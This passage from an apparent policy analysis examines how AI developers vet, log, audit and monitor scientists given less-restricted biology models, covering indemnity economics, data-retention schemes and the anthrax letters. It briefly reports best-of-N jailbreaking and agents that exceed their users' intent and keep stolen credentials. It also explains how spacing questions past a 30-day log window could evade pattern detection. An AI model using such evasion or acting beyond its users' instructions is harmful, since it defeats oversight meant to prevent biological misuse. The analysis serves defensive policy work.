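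If a PI at the university ticked the boxes alone, OpenAI might have no enforceable contract with the university. It would then have granted the exemption in return for promises about insider-risk controls, reporting and indemnity that the university never made. Someone who claims authority they lack can also be personally liable to the other party, so the PI might have put their own money at risk without realising it.

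Central review also lets the university decide whether it can keep the promises. The PI cannot order the human resources department to run background checks or the security office to review accounts. The virology group's three-week wait for the lawyers was probably useful, even if it was annoying.

### Whether the threat of paying makes institutions careful

OpenAI could justify its indemnity as a deterrent. That argument holds only if the university can control its researchers, will do so if it has to pay for their misconduct, and has enough money to pay.

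Universities have some control, since they can close accounts, withhold laboratory space and require biosafety approval. They have much less control over what a postdoc types into an AI model, and a professor who brings in large grants can resist supervision by threatening to leave.

Fining the institution may work better than fining the researcher. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, models a firm whose owner hires a worker to prevent accidents. A regulator chooses the total fine for an accident and how to split it between them. If the owner must ensure that the worker can pay the fine, the split makes no difference, because the owner and worker can offset it by adjusting the worker's pay. But if the worker may be unable to pay the fine, any share the regulator puts on the worker lowers the amount it can expect to collect, which gives the owner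 less reason to reward care. In this model, the regulator therefore minimises accidents by putting the whole fine on the owner.

Pommey writes about firms in general, and a university has less control over a professor than an owner has over a worker. Pommey also assumes in the model that the owner can pay.

The second premise, that a university will act if it has to pay, is doubtful because the people who choose the precautions are often not the people who pay. The university would probably pay a judgment from central funds, while the laboratory would have much of the inconvenience of separating duties and reviewing accounts. The university can reduce this mismatch by charging the department. Southern Utah University, for example, warns departments that they may be accountable for damage from contract terms they failed to negotiate.

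The third premise has the most serious problem, which is that a defendant may be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay the full amount it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 of harm gives them no reason to be careful.

In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident given that care, and *H* is the harm. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)H*. A risk-neutral defendant whose assets *A* are less than *H* minimises *x + p(x)A* instead. The defendant takes less care as *A* falls relative to *H*, and takes none if *A* is low enough.

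Suppose a private university has $2 billion and misuse of its access could start an epidemic costing $500 billion. Without extra controls, the chance of such an epidemic is 1 in 100,000 a year. Controls costing $500,000 a year would cut that to 1 in 500,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real probabilities.

| Yearly figure | Without controls | With controls | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
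| Expected harm to everyone | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Expected payment by the private university | $20,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Expected payment if the law limits it to $500,000 | $5 | $1 | $4 |

The controls would benefit society by eight times what they cost, but the university would spend $500,000 to save itself $16,000. The threat of having to pay would justify the programme for the university only if it had assets of at least $62.5 billion, and few if any universities have that much.

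The last row uses the Texas limit on a public institution's liability for deaths and injuries in a single incident. Even that limit overstates the institution's likely liability, because Texas allows such claims only when the injury involves vehicles, motor-driven equipment or the condition or use of property. A flask of virus might count as property, but an AI model's answer probably would not.

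Shavell finds that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a defendant who takes proper care owes nothing. In the example, the controls would save the university the whole $20,000, which is still far too little. The addendum does not provide even this saving, because a careful university still pays if a student breaks the terms. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that the problem is worse under negligence when precautions cost money, as most of a university's would.

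The indemnity works better for small claims. A university can pay OpenAI's $300,000 legal bill in full, so it has good reason to review accounts and stop people sharing logins. Those reviews would also make a serious attack somewhat harder, but the university will spend only as much on them as the small claims justify.

### What could work when money runs out

Insurance could make the university face the full cost in advance. A fair premium for the $500 billion risk would be $5 million a year without the controls and $1 million with them, so an insured university would pay $500,000 for the controls. But it has little reason to buy the policy, because 99.6% of the premium would cover losses beyond its $2 billion. This is why Shavell considers making insurance compulsory.

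Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the university is. If it cannot, the premium stays the same whatever the university does, and Shavell shows that the university may then take less care than it would without insurance. An insurer could check that a university reviews its accounts every quarter, but would find it much harder to check whether the named lead understands the queries. The insurer would also need $500 billion to honour the policy, so it might be judgment-proof too.

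A developer could instead admit only institutions with enough assets to cover the harm. Shavell (2005) shows that people whose assets match the possible harm have the right incentives. But here the rule would exclude almost every university, including many that could afford the $5 million expected cost. It might also shift approvals towards a few very large companies.

The threat of losing access is more promising because it does not depend on a catastrophe or on the university's wealth. If access were worth $2.5 million a year to the university, and the controls cut the yearly chance of losing it from 30% to 5%, they would save $625,000 a year on average, more than they cost. The threat is weaker if the university can easily switch to another developer, and it depends on the first developer noticing small breaches.

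Many universities would fear losing research grants more than losing access to an AI model, and a funder could stop paying long before a court reached a judgment. However, stopping all of a university's grants would punish hundreds of scientists who had nothing to do with the breach, so administrators may doubt that a funder would do it. A threat to stop only the responsible laboratory's grants is easier to believe.

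Personal penalties fall on the people who make the choices. Shavell notes that the fear of prison can deter someone whose assets are too small for a fine to matter. Pommey's argument against fining the worker does not rule out other personal penalties, because a researcher with no savings can still lose their career or liberty. These penalties should make a PI less likely to ignore a warning, but they will do less to stop someone already prepared to commit mass murder.

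Shavell also suggests extending liability to a richer party that can control whoever causes the harm. With vetted access, the obvious candidate is the developer, which chose to lift the block and can restore it.

### How vetting affects the developer's own liability

Whether vetting raises or lowers a developer's legal exposure depends on what the developer would do without it. If OpenAI would otherwise give everyone the less restricted model, vetting should lower its exposure, because fewer dangerous people get access and OpenAI can show a court that it took precautions. If it would otherwise keep the block for everyone, each exemption adds a risk that OpenAI chose to take.

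In an ordinary negligence claim, the victims would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused their injuries by doing so. A developer that checked the university's biosafety approval has a good argument that it met the standard of care. It can also argue that the student's crime, not its own decision, caused the outbreak, especially if the PI lied on the form. Courts sometimes reject that defence when the crime is the danger that the precautions were meant to prevent.

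Vetting also produces evidence that victims can use against the developer. The developer has a record of who the researchers were and what they planned, so it can hardly claim that a risk described in the application was unforeseeable. Under the American doctrine of negligent entrustment, someone can be liable for giving a dangerous object to a person they should have known would misuse it, such as a car to a drunk driver. It is uncertain whether a court would extend this doctrine to an AI service. If one did, a careless approval might look worse than no vetting, because the developer already had the warning signs.

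The developer's other statements could also weaken its defense if it argued that the student could have found the same help in a textbook. Anthropic has written that Fable 5's underlying model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere, so it would struggle to make that argument about the model.

The contract gives the developer little protection from lawsuits by victims, who never agreed to its liability caps and disclaimers. An indemnity lets the developer recover damages from the university, but in the example the university runs out of money after $2 billion. OpenAI would have to pay the rest of any judgment against it, so it still has a reason to vet carefully. The university can pay small claims in full, so they give OpenAI less reason to do so.

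Pommey also models two partners who both work to prevent accidents and may both be unable to pay. In that model, the best rule splits the penalty roughly equally, with somewhat more on the partner with greater average resources. The result applies only loosely to a developer and a university, because they are not partners sharing profits, but it suggests that an indemnity is a poor way to prevent disasters if it moves the cost from a rich developer to a poorer university.

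A fairer clause would make the university pay, up to a fixed sum it could afford or insure, if it neglected controls it had promised to maintain. OpenAI would bear losses above that sum and any losses caused by failures in its own vetting. The university would still have a reason to close the departed postdoc's account, and OpenAI would have a stronger reason to check that the account had been closed.

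## Logging and storing researchers' queries

A query log stores users' prompts and the model's outputs. Developers rely on it to catch misuse by people they have already approved. If nobody closes a departed postdoc's account, anything a colleague does through that account appears in the log under her name.

Some misuse can be detected only by reading many sessions together. Suppose the virology group's doctoral student asks one week which changes let the virus escape antibodies, the next week how to grow it, and a month later how researchers measure its spread between animals. Each question is ordinary in vaccine work, but together they could belong to either a vaccine project or an attempt to make a more dangerous virus. A system that checks each question and then discards it would not flag them for further review. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data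 retention* gives a similar example from cybersecurity, in which requests that look like ordinary research turn out to be part of an attempted attack.

A query log would also show anyone who opened it what the research group hopes to publish next year. It might contain virus sequences from patient samples that a hospital shared on strict terms, or a vaccine candidate that belongs to a biotech company. A rival laboratory might learn more from a month of prompts than from the eventual paper, because the prompts include the ideas that failed.

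Zero data retention (ZDR) protects a research group's secrets because the developer keeps no record of the group's queries. The developer can still screen each request as it arrives, but it cannot compare that request with earlier ones.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention as a normal option on its strongest models. The change applies to a contract category that Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as models that are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The first two models in the category were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic later added the 5.1 versions. In November, Anthropic still required 30-day retention by default for Mythos models, including the new Mythos 5.2.

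Under Anthropic's service terms, the customer agrees that the company may keep and review inputs, outputs and "other data" about the customer's use of a Covered Model, even if the customer was previously promised zero data retention (ZDR). This term sets no time limit. The 30-day figure comes from Anthropic's help pages, which differ slightly. *Covered Models* gives 30 days as a minimum, while *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes automatic deletion after 30 days. A careful university lawyer would ask for the period in writing.

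The retention rule applies to particular models, whether or not the customer has an exemption. A bank that uses Fable 5 for spreadsheets has to accept retention. A biologist with an exemption on one of Anthropic's Opus models might not have to, because the company's September list of Covered Models did not include Opus. The access programme may still require retention separately.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example after the automated systems flag something. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot change or suppress. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and get audit logs of access to their data. A university without those features has to trust Anthropic to check its own reviewers.

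Anthropic keeps data it would otherwise delete if the law requires it. It can also keep conversations that its safety systems have flagged, for up to two years according to its *API and data retention*. Anthropic describes these exceptions as rare, but flagging may be more common for a virologist, whose normal work resembles what the systems are meant to detect. Her most sensitive prompts could then stay on file about 24 times as long as her routine ones.

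Some Anthropic features have their own retention periods. Uploaded files remain until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date. Transcripts from agents that Anthropic hosts remain until deleted, and transcripts from apps such as Claude Code can be kept for six years by default. A principal investigator who promised a hospital that all data would be deleted after 30 days could easily be wrong.

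Anthropic justifies keeping records mostly by citing cybersecurity threats. These include espionage, data extortion campaigns and "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. The Stack quotes Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, saying that unusual activity is much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour". Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues for storing data for a meaningful period without explaining why that period should be 30 days.

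Biology is slower than hacking. Experiments take weeks, so someone in a working laboratory could space out revealing questions with little delay to their work. A person who needed answers to six such questions could ask one every 31 days and finish in about five months. No two of the questions would be in the same 30-day record, unless an early one triggered a flag and Anthropic kept it for longer.

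Keeping every prompt for a year would close much of that gap, but it would also expose a year of unpublished work. A better compromise might be to delete the prompts after 30 days and keep a short summary of each project's topics for as long as the approval lasts. The summary would show that a vaccine project had moved towards studying transmissibility without preserving the group's data.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

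Anthropic expected the 30-day rule to be unpopular with customers and to "pose real risks to our business success", according to a company report that Metz quotes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI previewed an alternative on 19 August. Anthropic announced its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. EFS keeps the record but moves it to storage that the customer controls. Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November.

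If the virology group's university qualified, the system would work roughly like this:

1. An administrator sets up storage in the university's own cloud account. The university holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit log.
2. A researcher sends a prompt. Anthropic's real-time safeguards still apply, so EFS does not unlock any extra biology.
3. The system writes an encrypted safety record to the university's storage. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), it can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. The university must keep it for 30 days.
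4. Automated software looks for patterns across the stored records in what Metz describes as "occasional 15-minute scans". It looks for attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons and for signs that someone has stolen a login. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards.
5. If the software finds a possible problem, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts. The prompts and responses are not in it.
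6. The university's security staff review the transcripts and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the conversations.

The review in the last step may be difficult. Exame reports that the customer's staff cannot read the safety records directly because the system stores them in a protected format, but Abdullahi reports that those staff review the flagged transcripts. Both could be true if the university keeps a readable copy of its conversations and looks up the identification numbers there. Without one, it might receive an alert that it cannot investigate. The university should settle this before it turns the system on.

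Anthropic does not charge for EFS and expects customers to pay their cloud providers little for storage. Staff will probably cost more. Help Net Security noted in September that customers who adopt the system also need people to handle its alerts. A bank already has a security team on call, but a biology department is unlikely to have a team that can distinguish a vaccine experiment from a dangerous one.

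### Whether approved biologists can use it

Some customers have access to EFS, but Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible. The investment firm Bridgewater, the software company Salesforce and the payments company Stripe were the first to try it, in private tests. Anthropic also consulted healthcare companies about the design, and it cites drug-safety reports as an example of material that outsiders may not be allowed to see.

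The rules for life scientists are less clear. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 page presents EFS as the way to use Mythos with ZDR and does not restrict it to security work. Until EFS becomes available, Anthropic lets eligible customers in the Cyber Verification Program keep ZDR for Mythos 5.2 if they already have it, but the page includes no such offer for the Life Sciences Verification Program. The reason may be that security firms, which got Mythos months before biologists did, already had ZDR contracts to preserve. An approved biology group should assume that the 30-day rule applies until Anthropic confirms in writing that the group can use EFS.

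Anthropic separately let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until EFS was ready. That offer is of little use to a virologist, because Fable blocks the work she needs help with.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to subscribers without an enterprise plan, which is a further problem for small laboratories. The beta is also available on Anthropic's developer platform and through cloud providers, but not to a group that types its questions into an ordinary chat window. Even on the developer platform, Exame reports, coverage does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch jobs or hosted agents, all of which a protein designer may well use.

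### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar design called Private Safety Processing (PSP). Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff do not see the content. The customer can keep the records on its own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the records but the customer holds the keys.

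By November, OpenAI had added PSP to the data rules for its API. The company keeps API abuse-monitoring logs for customers without special approval for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it considers this reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Customers approved for ZDR can combine it with PSP if they set up their own storage.

| Arrangement | Who holds the records | How long | Can the developer's staff read them? | Who learns of a flag |
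| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's default for Covered Models | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | 30 days; up to two years if flagged | Yes, through a controlled path | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's EFS | The customer | 30 days | No | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without the text |
| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | The customer | No period given in the announcement | No | The customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets its category and severity |
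| OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | No separate period given in the API rules | Only if the law requires it | As above |

Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic withdraws it for a whole model at once, while OpenAI can withdraw it for a particular customer and model after written notice. OpenAI may then apply Private Retention, under which it stores content but keeps it from human reviewers. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead apply Safety Retention, which lets its staff read content that its classifiers flag. A university could therefore sign up for ZDR and later be told that OpenAI staff can read its flagged biology prompts.

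Whatever privacy arrangement a customer has, OpenAI also keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse for manual review and reporting.

The two designs differ more in what happens after an alert. Anthropic expects the customer's staff to examine the conversation and report back. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the customer, which can appeal by sharing the content. If the system wrongly flagged the doctoral student, the PI might have to show OpenAI the group's unpublished work to clear her. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false alarms.

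### What GPT-Rosalind users can expect

Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not enable zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI says data protections depend on the approved product, the contract and the workspace's settings. Institutional applicants review the available data-handling options when they apply. Enterprise customers can also get workspaces for regulated data and a business associate agreement, the contract that US health-privacy law requires before a vendor handles patients' information for a hospital.

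These enterprise arrangements do not automatically apply to the group's Rosalind Academic Plan. OpenAI's help page for GPT-Rosalind gives no retention period and refers academic users to the plan's data-handling information. The API's retention settings do not apply either, because the plan does not include the API.

The virology group should therefore find out what its workspace stores before anyone pastes in unpublished data. Until then, it can keep patients' details and the biotech company's sequences out of its prompts. These precautions will make the model less useful for some tasks, and a busy postdoc may be tempted to skip them.

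### What a useful log contains

A reviewer who found the prompt "Compare the variants in folder B and rank them" in the log would learn almost nothing from it alone, and would need several other pieces of information to judge it.

| Log entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Person | To check that an approved member asked, and to know whom to ask about it |
| Project | To compare the question with the approved application |
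| Model version and safeguards | To know what help was available, since Fable and Mythos share a model but have different filters |
| Tool calls | To see what the model did, such as searching a database or running a protein design program |
| Files | To find out which virus the question was about |
| Time and session | To put related questions together |

Of these, the project is the easiest to overlook. A log can show that the doctoral student asked about transmissibility, but this is a breach only if the approved project excludes it. Anthropic lets customers set retention for each workspace, and OpenAI lets them set it for each API project. A laboratory could open a separate workspace or API project for each piece of approved work, so that every query was labelled automatically. People would sometimes use the wrong one, but that is a smaller problem than having no labels.

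Files are harder to log because good privacy practice can keep their contents out of the record. OpenAI advises GPT-Rosalind users to leave large datasets in their own storage and let the model run targeted analyses on them. The raw data then stay with the laboratory, but the log may not show which virus the files describe. The laboratory's university could store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. In a later dispute, the university could use the hash to prove which file the model had used, without having given the developer a copy beforehand.

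A log with all these entries is more intrusive than a list of prompts, so the university should decide who needs each entry. The developer's software may need to link two queries from the same person, but it does not need her name to do so.

### Shared accounts and autonomous agents

Laboratory colleagues may be tempted to share a login when seats are scarce. OpenAI forbids this in its rules for GPT-Rosalind, and its *Privacy and policies* describes the company's accounts as for individual use.

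If all five members of the virology group used the PI's account, the log would record their queries as one person's. Monitoring software might flag the PI because questions about the second virus appeared next to the vaccine work. It might also miss a change in one member's behaviour, because the mix of queries had always made the account look erratic. If the university asked who had typed a worrying question, any of the five could deny it.

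The API creates the same problem even when nobody breaks a rule. A program usually identifies itself with a key, a long password that belongs to a project or an organisation. If the whole group uses one analysis program, all the group's queries may arrive under the same key. If a thief copies the key, the thief's queries also appear to come from the group, and each can seem ordinary on its own.

The program could attach a user code to each query, while the university kept the list matching codes to names. The developer would see that "user 4" had asked all the questions about the second virus, and the university could look up user 4's name. This would make the log more useful and give the developer less personal information.

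Agents make it harder to tell who asked a question. Suppose a postdoc tells an agent on Friday to find out why one vaccine candidate binds poorly and to suggest replacements. By Monday it has sent 400 requests, a few of which concern transmissibility. The log lists them all under her name, although she wrote none of them and may not have read them.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an attack on about 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic designed EFS to look for both deliberate misuse and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

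To tell these cases apart, the log has to connect each request to the agent that made it, to any agent that assigned it the task, and to the person who gave the original instruction. It should also record any steps that person approved. The postdoc could then show that she asked about binding and that the agent departed from her request. Without this record, she would have no defence, and someone who had deliberately asked about transmissibility could blame the agent.

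Even a complete chain of records identifies only the account that started the work. It does not prove who was using the account, and it gives little evidence of what they meant to do.

### Privacy objections and the developers' replies

Researchers may object to anyone outside their research group reading their prompts. Anthropic replies that automated systems do most of the checking and that it does not train its models on enterprise data without permission. EFS and PSP go further by keeping prompts from the developer's staff entirely.

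The companies that helped to design EFS wanted their own staff to review alerts because they already had clearance to see confidential material. A doctoral student might prefer a reviewer at Anthropic, who has probably never heard of her. A reviewer at her university could compete with her supervisor or sit on the committee that examines her thesis. The university should choose reviewers from outside her department, even though they will know less about the science.

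#### Staff monitoring and data protection law

Anthropic's terms for Team and Enterprise plans require the customer to tell users that it can access their data, give any notices the law requires and obtain any necessary consents.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a university that monitors its researchers needs a legal basis for doing so, must tell them about it and must collect no more data than it needs. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for them, the university must assess that risk first. Staff consent is usually a poor legal basis, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer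 had warned him in advance. American law generally gives employers more freedom to monitor their own systems.

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Developers usually describe themselves as processors. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024), for example, included safety monitoring among the services it provided on the customer's behalf. That description is less convincing when a developer keeps records against the customer's wishes and uses them to monitor the customer. A regulator could decide that the developer is a controller for that purpose and owes duties directly to the researchers. EFS and PSP reduce the amount of data the developer receives, but the developer still decides what the software looks for.

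#### Court orders, theft and metadata

Legal obligations can override a promise to delete data. In the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep content it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said it had to comply but was challenging the demand. True ZDR gives the best protection because there is no stored text to hand over. EFS offers less protection, since a court could order the university to preserve or produce the records in its own storage. A public university might also receive requests under its state's open-records law, although many states exempt unpublished research.

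Stored records can also be dangerous. An approved virologist's log may contain detailed answers that the developer refuses to give to the public, so a thief could get much of the benefit of an exemption without passing any checks. If the developer holds all such logs, one break-in could expose many laboratories. If each university holds its own, a thief gets less from each break-in, but some universities will have weak security. Encryption helps as long as the university stores the keys separately and protects them well.

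Logs can still contain sensitive information after the query text is removed. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata and safety signals as well as prompts. A log entry that links a named university to a severe biological alert could damage the university's reputation, even if the alert was false and nobody at the developer saw the query.

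#### Whether logging discourages research

Researchers who know that software scans their queries for signs of weapons work may avoid some legitimate questions, which could make research less safe. If the doctoral student suspects that an escape mutation also helps the virus spread, her group needs to know before anyone grows the mutated virus. She might keep the suspicion to herself if she worries about triggering an alert.

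The available evidence on whether logging deters use concerns institutions more than individual scientists. Anthropic says that many of the businesses it consulted, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention. This shows that logging can keep organisations away from a model, but not how often scientists who already have access hold back questions. Developers could learn more through anonymous surveys asking approved users which questions they had avoided.

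The developers' privacy promises only partly address this fear, because the student may worry less about who reads her question than about whether it could make the whole group lose access. A university could reassure her by explaining in advance what happens after an alert, and by giving her someone to consult before she asks a question that might trigger one.

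## Audit rights and the detection of misuse by approved users

The virology group's university has told OpenAI that it reviews who can use the exempted model. OpenAI is relying on attestation if it accepts that statement, auditing if it has somebody compare the university's account list with its staff records, and monitoring if it uses software to examine what the group asks.

Monitoring could detect a doctoral student's question about transmissibility within minutes, but it would not show that a postdoc whose account is still open left for industry months ago. An auditor with the staff list would notice the postdoc's departure immediately but might never learn of the question. The principal investigator's attestation covers everything on the form, but it is reliable only if the investigator understood the form, answered truthfully and has kept it up to date.

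Strictly speaking, an audit right is a contract term that requires the institution to let the developer, or someone the developer appoints, examine its records, controls or premises. A right to ask for documents is weaker because the institution chooses what to send.

### Who may inspect whom

OpenAI's published terms for biology customers contain no audit right in this sense. They include its biology addendum, the May 2025 version of its services agreement, and its *Service terms*, which it updated on 13 November 2026. Institutions that join the GPT-Rosalind preview also accept separate terms, which could include an audit right. The contracts behind Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program could also include one, but the program's public pages deal mostly with applications and settings.

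The addendum gives OpenAI a substitute for an audit right. The fifth clause lets the company make continued access conditional on more documents, "assurances" or new requirements, so it could tell the university to admit an inspector or lose the exemption. This is nearly as good as an audit right while the university wants to keep the model, but of very little use once the university has decided to leave. The university is also worse off than it would be with a proper audit clause, because the addendum sets no limit on what OpenAI can ask to see.

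OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* gives the company audit rights over its subcontractors. OpenAI or its chosen auditor may review a subcontractor's documents, evidence and facilities during the contract and for a year afterwards. It must give reasonable notice, come during business hours and look only at what it reasonably needs to check compliance. Subcontractors must also give OpenAI a list of everyone on the job, update it within 24 hours of any change, review access at least every quarter and hand over relevant logs on request.

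A consultant who handles OpenAI's confidential data therefore faces closer inspection than a laboratory that uses its less restricted biology models. This may be partly because OpenAI pays the consultant and can insist on inspection, while the laboratory is a customer that could go to a competitor.

The university's right to inspect OpenAI is clearer than OpenAI's right to inspect the university. The services agreement lets customers request OpenAI's independent security audit reports once a year. OpenAI's data processing addendum also lets customers audit or inspect the company at their own expense, to the extent data protection law requires.

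### What an audit of the virology group would check

The subcontractor rules are a reasonable model for how to check accounts, but proposals for controlling dangerous biological data are more relevant to biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends keeping hazardous data for AI training in trusted research environments, where approved users bring their code to the data and only outputs that pass a risk check can leave. These environments are typically organised around the "Five Safes": safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs.

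The proposal concerns training data, but its headings also apply to a laboratory's access to a model. An audit needs an additional heading for incidents.

| Heading | What the auditor compares | What the virology group's records would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Active accounts with the human resources list | The departed postdoc's account is still open |
| Projects | The application with the biosafety committee's approvals | The second virus is missing from the application |
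| Data | Files the model used with the terms on which the group received them | Whether a hospital allowed outside processing of its patients' samples |
| Settings | Users' permissions with the dates and results of access reviews | The PI has been reviewing their own access |
| Outputs | Material sent outside the group with the rule on internal use | Whether the biotech collaborator received the model's answers |
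| Incidents | Internal complaints with the notices sent to OpenAI | Whether OpenAI heard about each violation within 24 hours |

The auditor should get these records from someone other than the PI wherever possible. If the PI forgot to close the postdoc's account, a staff list that the PI types from memory may well still include the postdoc.

Reading queries at random is a poor way to find a project that has moved beyond its approved purpose. Suppose the group sent 6,000 queries in six months and 30 of them concerned the second virus. An auditor who read 100 at random would have about a 40% chance of seeing any of those 30. Searching the log for the names of viruses not listed in the application would find them in seconds, unless somebody had used a code name or named the virus only in a file.

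Some topics are worth searching for whatever the application covers, and an auditor could start with high-consequence select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biological requests models refuse, recommends opening some restricted content to verified scientists under institutional oversight, but keeping content about these agents restricted even for them.

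The auditor also has to know that nobody has edited the records. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software that screens genome designs produced with AI agents and attaches a signed "passport" to each design. The passport ties the screening result to the user's access tier and to a hash of the inputs, so a later change to any of them would show up. The software signs passports with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check signatures. A laboratory that held the key could forge its own passports, so someone outside the audited laboratory should hold it.

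*BioFirewall* includes several safeguards that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends for biological design tools. One is managed access, which bases permission on both the risk of the request and the user's verified legitimacy. The software has an interface for a credential check, but no working authority backs it. An auditor would therefore still need to find out who had verified the virology group, and how.

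Universities can fairly object to audits because an auditor could see a vaccine candidate before the research group has patented it, and the developer may be a competitor. Anthropic, for example, has set up its own biology laboratory, as Business Standard reported. An independent auditor could examine the records and tell the developer only which controls had failed. That auditor would need to know some virology as well as computer security.

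Infrequent inspections are another problem. If a developer had 1,000 approved institutions and paid for 50 inspections a year, each institution would be visited once every 20 years on average. The developer would do better to give priority to institutions with the most dangerous projects or with records that look odd, and to choose a few others at random so that none could be sure of avoiding a visit.

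### The anthrax letters

Even a perfect audit would show only that the right people had access and that the university was supervising them, not what any of them intended to do. Vetting does not always keep dangerous people out, though some supporters of vetted access might argue that careful vetting would. The strongest counterexample to that argument comes from a US Army laboratory.

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent about two decades at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, where he worked on anthrax vaccines. He had a security clearance and a professional reason to handle the bacterium. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court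 tested the evidence.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the FBI's scientific work in 2011 but did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link between the letters and a flask of spores that Ivins looked after. But it said that the science alone could not definitively establish where the spores in the letters came from, and that the FBI had not ruled out other explanations for the match.

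If the FBI was right about Ivins, a clearance and years of trusted work did not stop an insider from carrying out an attack. Defenders of vetting can answer that he was badly vetted. A panel of behavioural experts later examined his psychiatric records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from holding a clearance. More thorough checks might have kept him out. But many people with a psychiatric history are no danger to anyone, and a developer has neither the right nor the competence to read a virologist's medical file.

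Records did not stop the attack either. The Army institute's door system logged when Ivins entered the high-containment laboratories, and investigators later argued that he had spent an unusual number of nights there before the letters went out. At the time, a vaccine researcher working late with anthrax did not seem alarming, and the entries became suspicious only after investigators had another reason to look at him.

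One case cannot show how much vetting reduces risk, because many other cleared scientists worked with dangerous pathogens and attacked nobody. But the case makes it hard to argue that vetting eliminates the risk. A developer that lifts its biology blocks for approved users therefore needs a way to detect misuse by them.

### Why approved users are harder to monitor

A question about how to grow a virus stands out on a public chatbot because most users never ask one, but an approved virology group may ask it every week. If a developer flagged every dangerous-looking query from its approved biologists, it would mostly flag work it had already approved.

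Vetted access also removes some of the checks that would otherwise stop a harmful request. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology queries and launched it in June without automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) names trusted access and responsible deployment as the primary safeguard. OpenAI did train the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but a malicious scientist has a strong incentive to make the request look innocent.

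Without real-time blocking, OpenAI is likely to discover misuse only after the user has read the answer. Discovery at that point is more likely to prevent harm in biology than in a cyberattack, because someone with a laboratory protocol may still have weeks of bench work ahead. But if a reviewer takes two months to examine a flag, it may be too late.

To assess a query, OpenAI uses safety classifiers, indicators about the account or organisation, information from the customer and, where available, review by specialists. It also considers whether the activity fits the approved use. A question about how a mosquito-borne virus escapes antibodies would fit the virology group's application, but the same question from a company approved to study cancer drugs would need an explanation.

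Comparing a user's activity with the approved use is the most promising of these signals because it does not depend on the topic being rare. If the application was vague, however, OpenAI has little to compare that activity with.

### A hundred false flags for two misusers

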